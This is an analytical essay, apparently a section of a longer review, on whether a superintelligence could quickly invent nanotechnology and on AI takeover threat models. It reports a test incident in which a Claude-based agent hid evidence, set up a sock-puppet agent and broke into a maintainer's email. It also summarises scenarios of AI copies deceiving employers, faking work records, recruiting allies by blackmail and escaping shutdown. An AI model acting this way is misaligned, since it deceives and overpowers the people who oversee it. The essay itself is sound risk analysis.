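The best available guide is probably how closely a project resembles each past case. A protein device made of familiar parts, which suppliers can produce to order, somewhat resembles the vaccine, and a few months for a simple one doesn't seem absurd. A diamond-like factory that copies itself looks more like fusion did in 1960. The basic physics is known and the calculations look encouraging, but nobody has yet run a machine that would show what the calculations left out.

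## How far faster thinking shortens development when experiments take time

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the person still spends an hour in the shop. The whole trip therefore drops from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

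For a research project, let *E* be the time that experiments take, *C* the time that people would spend thinking, and *s* the number of times faster the AI thinks. The total is

*T* = *E* + *C* / *s*

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose people would need twenty years for a project, fifteen for thinking and five for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish in 5 + 15/10 = 6.5 years. One that thinks a thousand times as fast would take five years and about five days. However fast it thought, an AI could not finish in under five years unless it changed the experiments. To finish in a month, it would have to cut the experiments to a sixtieth of their original length.

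### Ways to spend less time on experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this arithmetic. They reply that a clever enough researcher can shrink *E* itself by trading thought for tests. To see how, suppose a project needs *r* rounds of experiments, where each round depends on the results of the last. Each round takes time *d*, and the equipment takes time *B* to build or set up beforehand. Then

*T* = *B* + *r* × *d* + *C* / *s*

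In the twenty-year project, the five years of experiments might be sixty rounds of a month each. If the AI chose experiments well enough to need only 26 rounds, and found tests that took a week each, the experiments would take six months. That would save four and a half years, whereas raising the thinking speed from ten times human to a thousand times would save only a year and a half.

| Way to save time | What it reduces | What resists it |
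|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments better | Number of rounds | Facts that no existing data reveal |
| Run many tests at once | Number of rounds | Tests that depend on earlier results |
| Design quicker tests | Length of a round | Growth of cells, slow reactions, deliveries |
| Simulate instead of testing | Number of rounds | Errors in the simulation |
| Build faster equipment | Length of a round | Time needed to build the equipment |

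Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. Turning one cell into a billion takes about thirty doublings. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so it needs ten hours, but human cells that double once a day need a month. A good designer can often reduce this delay by using bacteria, or by making proteins in an extract of broken-up cells, which avoids growing a new culture for every test. Similarly, the AI can't speed up deliveries, but it can order supplies before it needs them.

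Tests that depend on earlier results are harder to avoid. An AI that can't tell which of ten designs for a tool will work can order all ten at once, but it can't test what the tool makes until it has a working tool. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building something that will work whichever guess turns out to be right. Their example is GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't. (The 1977 test satellite actually had a correction that controllers could switch on, so it too could work either way.) This works well for one uncertain question, but ten independent yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and few devices could allow for all of them.

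They also suggest developing a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that a fast-thinking AI could direct it without waiting for human technicians. That might greatly shorten later rounds, but developing the bacterium would itself take some rounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of researchers finding and removing bottlenecks, but it only partly supports their argument. Better methods and equipment let the project map most of the genome in its final two years, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Finishing two years early shortened its fifteen-year schedule by 13 per cent. Researchers had spent part of the early years developing the methods that made the last two so productive.

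They also point out that careful physicists could accept general relativity before the eclipse of 1919 confirmed it, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. (They say the test took eight years, but the eclipse came less than four years after Einstein completed the theory.) That is fair, but a theory about the existing world can be checked against old observations, and there are none of a machine that nobody has built. A recent discovery in biology shows the same difference. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found a system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Existing data were enough to find the system, but Anthropic's experts don't yet know what it does.

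### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much good choices can reduce the time spent on experiments. It used eight machine learning research tasks, in which an experiment usually means training a model. The AI under test described each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics chip and ran one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts tried the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt at each task was the standard for that task.

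Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach some score, the model would typically need about 17 to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the saving is in experiments that run one after another, the hardest kind to speed up.

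More thinking also seemed to reduce the need for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or received the result. The model began to write down numerical predictions and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent, but the interval ran from a 14 per cent fall to a 118 per cent rise, so there may have been no improvement.

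An AI that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the predictions with a naive guess that the score would be the same as last time, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. The best closed about half the gap between the two. If the current trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

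The quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. So models have mostly got faster at reaching good solutions, but an AI trying to build a new kind of machine would also need better solutions. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Early work on a molecular factory would probably resemble these harder versions, because failed experiments wouldn't come with a score.

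Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was entirely new. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so forty hours of computing may be too little for that kind of invention.

AI may be worse at choosing which problems to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

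In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses physical experiments and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of how many experiments this saves. The median reduction was sixfold, and savings tended to be larger when there were more quantities to adjust. But most studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random. A competent chemist does better than that, so the saving over a chemist is probably less than sixfold. The software was also mostly searching for the best settings within a range people had already chosen, which is much easier than working out what kind of machine to build.

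### What automated laboratories have done

The largest published project of this kind shows that a laboratory may spend little of its time on unavoidable waiting. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply in cell extracts. GPT-5 designed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. They tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

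Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so six rounds in sequence needed only five days of reaction time, or about 3 per cent of the six months. Some of the remaining time went on running up to 146 plates of samples in a round. Staff also had to deal with early results that varied too much between identical samples, so they diluted some ingredients and replaced others to help the machines measure them accurately. They bought chemicals requested in GPT-5's output, changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the extract.

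This supports the proponents, because a better-organised laboratory could presumably have finished much sooner with the same chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and automated laboratories as a way to remove it. But GPT-5's proposals included several enzymes that the team mostly couldn't buy, and an AI inventing new machinery would run into that problem far more often. GPT-5 also spent six rounds just improving the mixture for an established way of making protein.

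Setting up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment also takes time, and AI has begun to do some of that work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents photographs of a laboratory and access to its equipment. The agents built a simulation of the room, planned the robots' movements in it and tried them on the real machines. Movements that worked in simulation were often accurate enough for carrying a plate of samples across the room, but not for gripping the plate or sliding it into an instrument, which requires precision of a millimetre or better. The agents had to learn those steps by trial and error on the real robot.

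At first the agents reasoned about each movement, which took too long for the chemistry to work. The system solved this by saving successful movements as fixed programs. After a person approved the plan, the system prepared 96 samples of tiny light-emitting crystals, sealed the plate and loaded it into an instrument. The crystals then took eight hours to grow, as they would have in any other laboratory.

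### How tight the bottleneck is

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments is likely to be a constraint "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". They expect very fast-thinking minds to notice that experiments are slowing them down and look for ways to reduce the delay. Evidence from automated laboratories makes it plausible that each round of experiments could be shortened, but we can infer less from it about how many rounds a new kind of machine would need.

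Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives experiments more weight. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he argues, an extremely intelligent system will be limited by things such as the fixed speed of cells, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He expects it to get around many of these limits over time.

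He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. His objection is that some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a certain time however many run side by side. In the formula, *r* × *d* has a minimum that matters much more in a one-year project than in a ten-year one.

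Amodei doesn't seem to have changed his mind. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the same definition of powerful AI, and Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that in November 2026 he still expected a century of medical progress in a decade. His forecast partly reflects clinical trials and respect for the law, which wouldn't constrain an AI trying to build a weapon, though the speed of cells and chemical reactions still would.

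Economists have a more general version of the formula, which allows for thought to replace experiments. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the capacity for experiments, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is −1, this gives the same result as the simple formula for a project split equally between thinking and experiments. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, unlimited thinking can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about AI research, says economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling somewhere between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

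The essay argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which would make the ceiling at least 32. It objects mainly that the economists' figures come from ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment has typically varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. A reader added that the ceiling depends on the starting point. For example, a company with today's computers but only one slow researcher could use the same formula to conclude, implausibly, that billions of superintelligences would make it only a few times faster. Both points give good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but neither gives a value of ρ for molecular machinery.

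Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the shortage is more basic than this. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he says, and for most skills nobody has recorded the necessary practice data. A model trained on what people write about a task is like AlphaZero trained on chess commentary instead of games. Higher sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no relevant data. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulated success is real. He notes that on one standard programming test, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

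Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce a superintelligence with broad abilities. If he is right, such a system will arrive later, after much wider use of AI, but it could still be very capable. His argument is stronger for brain hacking than for nanotechnology. He thinks the hardest data to simulate are people's preferences, which they reveal only when they make real choices. That is a serious problem for brain hacking, since there are few records of people resisting a determined attempt to control them. Nanotechnology doesn't depend on people's preferences, but an AI learning to operate CBN's microscope would still benefit from a record of many real attempts, which the company has but doesn't publish.

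At the optimistic end, Daniel Kokotajlo has guessed that superintelligent AI would need only a year or two to create a robot economy comparable to grass, apparently meaning one that reproduces about as fast as grass. He agreed that many things would hold it back, and said he wasn't confident. He was disagreeing with someone who seemed to expect such an economy to double about once a year for decades. An economy that doubles every year takes ten years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two weeks takes about five months. But this growth starts only after somebody has built the first machine that can copy itself.

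### Estimating the time to a first molecular factory

The research group Epoch AI thinks people have worked hard on how capable AI might become and have neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It proposes a way to test claims like hers:

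1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, how fast it works and what physical equipment it controls.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need, or what resources it would use.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks.

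Epoch AI suggests starting with a weaker system, in response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. A superintelligence might still succeed where the expert-level AIs would fail, but Epoch AI says that finding they would fail would still help people find out which abilities they disagree about.

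Epoch AI gives no estimate for nanotechnology. To apply its method, we can define the technology as a set of molecular machines in a vessel that can make at least ten different products on instruction, including all their own parts, from chemicals already on sale. The machines may work in water and needn't be made of diamond. We also assume that the AI is a superintelligence that knows the published literature, has money, and directs an automated laboratory and its staff, and that nobody interferes.

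The work has four stages, one after another: parts that bind and carry out reactions, parts that move under control, an assembler that follows instructions, and a complete factory that can make its own parts. Every number below is a guess.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking needed, at human speed | 100 years | 100 years |
| Speed-up in thinking | 10,000 times | 100 times |
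| Time to get a laboratory ready | 14 days | 365 days |
| Rounds of experiments per stage | 5 | 50 |
| Length of a round | 3 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **78 days** | **18 years** |

The calculation for the low case is

14 + (4 × 5 × 3) + 36,500 / 10,000 ≈ 78 days

and for the high case it is

365 + (4 × 50 × 30) + 36,500 / 100 = 6,730 days

A three-day round allows one day each to make DNA on a machine in the laboratory, run the reaction and measure the results. A thirty-day round is about the average for the GPT-5 project. The low case is very optimistic about the number of rounds, because it assumes the AI can invent each new kind of component in fewer rounds than GPT-5 spent improving mixtures for an established method. The high case assumes the laboratory never gets faster, although a superintelligence would surely try to speed it up.

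Thinking accounts for only about 5 per cent of the time in each case. If it were instantaneous, the low case would still take 74 days and the high case more than 17 years. In the low case, increasing either the number of rounds per stage from 5 to 50 or the length of each round from 3 days to 30 would raise the total to about 20 months. With 16 rounds per stage, ten days per round and mid-range values for the other inputs, the factory would take about two years. That is close to Cotra's expectation, but the inputs are too uncertain for this estimate to confirm it.

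Development in months is possible on favourable assumptions, but development in days would require the AI to get nearly everything right the first time. Even if the laboratory is ready and all the thinking is done, a one-week project has room for only two three-day rounds of experiments. In a year, an AI could fit in about 115 three-day rounds, but only 11 month-long rounds.

Both cases also assume that every stage can succeed. If no set of proteins can do one of the jobs, the AI will have to find another route. Diamond-like machinery would require further stages, and nobody knows how many. If it required four more stages of the same kind, the low case would rise to about four and a half months and the high case to about 35 years.

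Researchers could narrow the range now by measuring how quickly an automated laboratory can make a batch of designed proteins, test them and start on the next batch. The number of rounds needed is harder to estimate, but researchers could get a first figure for one of the four stages by having present-day AI try to design a simple protein motor that turns in one direction.

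## Whether the case for AI catastrophe depends on either claim

Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone if it needed eighteen years, rather than 78 days, to build a molecular factory. They offer nanotechnology as one example of how it could win, and they expect a mind so far ahead of ours to find another way if that one fails.

### Does it matter if the example fails?

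The list that Soares gave Carlsmith included computer hacking and biotechnology as well as nanotechnology. His colleague Rob Bensinger makes a similar argument about ability in MIRI's 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. AI might overtake human scientists because it is faster, better at mathematics or able to run on more hardware, and Bensinger thinks any one of these could be enough.

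Readers of titotal's investigation of diamond nanotechnology argued about such replacements using a story about a ship. Alice says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, who knows about steel and heat, explains why the boilers are sound. Alice then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The critic who told the story said that Alice could still be right, but that her listeners should now trust her forecast somewhat less.

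A defender of the proponents changed the story so that Alice's real theory is that there is a saboteur on board, and she mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Suppose the saboteur is MacGyver, a television hero who can improvise his way out of anything. The defender said that hearing Bob would then not change his estimate of the chance of sinking at all. The critic answered that people had presumably picked the boilers as one of the clearest ways to sink the ship. If ten such plans were all impossible, everyone should become less worried, so the failure of one plan should have at least a small effect.

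The critic is right about the direction. By the rules of probability,

P(AI wins) = P(wins | example works) × P(works) + P(wins | example fails) × P(fails)

The left side is an average of the two conditional probabilities, so if learning that the example works would raise someone's confidence, learning that it fails must lower it. How much it drops depends on the other routes.

### Five routes and one shared premise

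Suppose an AI has five possible routes to victory, and each has a 30 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83 per cent. But the routes may all depend on one doubtful premise. If that premise is true with probability *q*, and each route then works with probability *r*, the chance becomes

*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)⁵]

In every row of this table, each route taken alone still has a 30 per cent chance.

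| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance of each route if it is | At least one of five works | After one fails, cause unknown | After one fails for a reason of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared doubt) | 30% | 83% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 40% | 56% |
| 33% | 90% | 33% | 5% | 33% |

In the bottom row, having five routes is barely better than having one. The effect of a failure also depends heavily on its cause. If a route fails and nobody knows why, the most likely explanation is that the shared premise is false, and confidence should fall from 33 per cent to 5 per cent. If it fails for a reason specific to that route, the other four are as likely to work as before.

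The premise most worth checking is that a system can quickly invent a decisive technology with few physical experiments. Scenarios involving nanotechnology or unknown tricks of physics depend on it. A sensory exploit that controlled behaviour would depend on a similar premise about brains. Biotechnology probably depends on it less, because living things already copy themselves. Computer hacking hardly depends on it, since the attacker can practise on a private copy of the target system and see the result immediately. Bribery and ordinary deception don't depend on it.

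So the defender was mostly right about titotal's post, because its main findings were about the difficulty of working with diamond, a problem that doesn't affect the other routes. Evidence that any new kind of machine takes many rounds of testing, however, should lower confidence in every route that requires an invention. Confidence in hacking and bribery should stay about the same, though neither would obviously defeat an army.

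### Predicting the winner without the moves

Proponents often answer with chess. An amateur can't say which moves a champion will play against him, but he can be confident of losing. Chess ratings even allow a calculation. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points, which is 91 per cent for a lead of 400 and 99 per cent for a lead of 800.

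This is a good reply to anyone who demands the exact plan in advance. But the formula was fitted to a huge number of real games in which both players started with the same pieces. A player with only a king can't win, however brilliant. A superintelligence that can only type messages would similarly start with far fewer resources than humanity, so anyone making the argument needs some reason to think its position isn't hopeless. The claims about brain hacking and rapid nanotechnology were supposed to provide that reason.

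A reader in the ship discussion asked whether anyone should change their mind if he predicted ten winning moves for MacGyver, tried them himself and lost. They should, but only slightly, because we can infer little about a strong player from a weak player's failure. It would be more informative if many good analysts searched the position for years and never found a win.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares more broadly for predicting catastrophe from a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier AI systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. They compare the prediction to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The suspicion fits everything the colleague has done, but nobody has evidence for it.

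They mainly argue against the theory that AI systems will develop alien motives, and they don't discuss nanotechnology or mind control in any detail. They also dispute the related idea of a sharp line between a "before", when AI is too weak to be dangerous, and an "after", when people get no second chance. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

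Defenders of the doom argument have replied that a correct prediction counts only against people who predicted something else. If a fire grows in a house with a dog inside, that refutes people who said the fire would go out, but not people who said it would grow and the dog would survive. Those who expect powerful AI to turn out well and those who expect it to kill everyone may likewise predict the same things until very late. This is a fair point, and a claim that is hard to test can still be true, but the difficulty of testing it is also a reason for both sides to be less confident.

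Researchers can at least partly test the claims about brain hacking and rapid nanotechnology. Falling back on the general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to cause a catastrophe makes the case much harder to test.

The dispute about catastrophe is also narrower than the title of the Mechanize essay suggests. Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay with two others, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed that either figure was high enough for the world to need a plan.

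### Winning by numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems about as capable as people want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and asks whether they could succeed.

His answer starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra for a human-level system built around 2036, he calculates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for a year. For instance, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the number of copies is

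10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky compares such a population to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age people. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. If training took only a ten-thousandth as much computing, the same sum would give just 32,000 copies, so a great deal depends on how much hardware AI companies own.

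The copies would need somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies through lies, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have those allies rent property and servers. The copies could also fake their work records so that a company thought its computers were busy making it money. Most of the copies would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution.

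None of this requires hacking human brains or building nanotechnology, but it does require many AI systems to share a goal and trust one another. Critics reply that any method one AI could use to check another's intentions might also help people check those intentions. The objection seems strong if the systems come from rival companies, but weaker if they are copies of a single model.

Catastrophe might also happen without any attack. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Paul Christiano described people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In his scenario, the AI workforce would be much more powerful than its employers and could stop them from reversing course. The employers would have no other way to get the work done, and almost all the world's workers would be AIs that opposed the change.

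This version needs wide deployment and plenty of time, but hardly any secrecy. People disagree about how bad it would be. One commentator on Carlsmith's work argued that a future in which AIs lawfully outcompete people and end up with most of the wealth would be much better than a violent takeover, and perhaps not very bad.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano has since become far more worried about the near future. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast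 as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

He gave shorter-term estimates in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace, and that the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano has in mind. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that runs it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano also expects such a system to recruit allies and play people off against each other. In a lecture quoted in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that a government might try to shut the system down, but the public might not know whether the trouble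 came from AI or from a government or company abusing AI.

He gave a small real example of this kind of manipulation. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete its task. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a human maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent responded with tricks that any competent human fraudster could have thought of: it hid evidence of what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

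Christiano's timetable depends on fast discovery in AI research. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI development. Experiments in that field run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or chemicals to arrive, and AI is already good at choosing which experiments to run. Someone could therefore accept his forecast and still think that a molecular factory would take decades of research by humans, or years of research by a superintelligence.

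### Armies and power stations

An AI without nanotechnology would still have to deal with armed people. Jake Steckler used to command a US military company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People operate the equipment, it is mostly offline, and even today's "AI-enabled" drones need someone to launch them.

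Steckler doubts that the military will hand over control quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He accepts that an AI could overcome any one obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

That last step needs the same care as multiplying the probabilities of the four nanotechnology premises, because the obstacles aren't independent. For example, an AI that could persuade generals to stand down wouldn't need to seize their helicopters. Steckler's evidence is strong against a takeover by force within months. It is weaker against Karnofsky's version, in which armed forces have years to adopt AI because it is useful, and it hardly applies to gradual loss of control. Rapid nanotechnology would avoid most of his obstacles at once, which helps explain why proponents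 like the example.

Killing everyone is harder than taking control. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI would soon stop running if it killed the people who maintain its electricity supply and computers before it had robots to do the job. The essay suggests that an AI could instead take over one country through human figureheads and build robots there before attacking the rest of the world. Its guess is that the construction might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. That looks optimistic, since people usually need several years to build one advanced chip factory. The essay also acknowledges that other countries might notice and attack first.

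### What would change if the two claims were false

The biggest difference is how much warning people would get. If outsiders had a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret project, they would notice a one-year project about 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹²). An AI that could build a molecular factory in a few weeks might therefore stay hidden, while one that had to build robot factories probably couldn't. People who notice might still fail to act, especially if they can't agree on who is responsible.

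The claims also affect whether a single isolated system is dangerous. If brain hacking works through typed text, a guard who reads the system's output is a serious weakness, however well the company has secured its computers. If it doesn't, isolation is much more useful, because a lone system can't draw on millions of copies or hire strangers. But isolation only helps if companies use it, and the Claude agent could reach GitHub.

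They may even affect whether an AI would try to take over. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, argues that the classic case for catastrophe leans heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Brain hacking and rapid nanotechnology are two of the main reasons people give for that assumption. Without it, an AI has to consider what happens if it fails. Let *S* be how much it values a successful takeover, *F* a failed one and *B* its best peaceful alternative. With a chance of success *p*, trying is worthwhile only if

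*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 90, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If peaceful cooperation is worth only 20 to it, a 21 per cent chance is enough. Carlsmith adds that an AI's scruples are more useful when it has fewer routes to success. Training an AI to dislike lying does little good if it can win without lying, but it might be enough if every realistic plan requires deceiving people.

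Slower threats leave more time for slow remedies such as laws, treaties and better computer security, but how much time depends on which threat is real. Christiano's scenario could be over within a year, before most legislatures had passed anything. Gradual loss of control would leave decades, but people would rely on AI for more of their work each year, which would make turning back harder.
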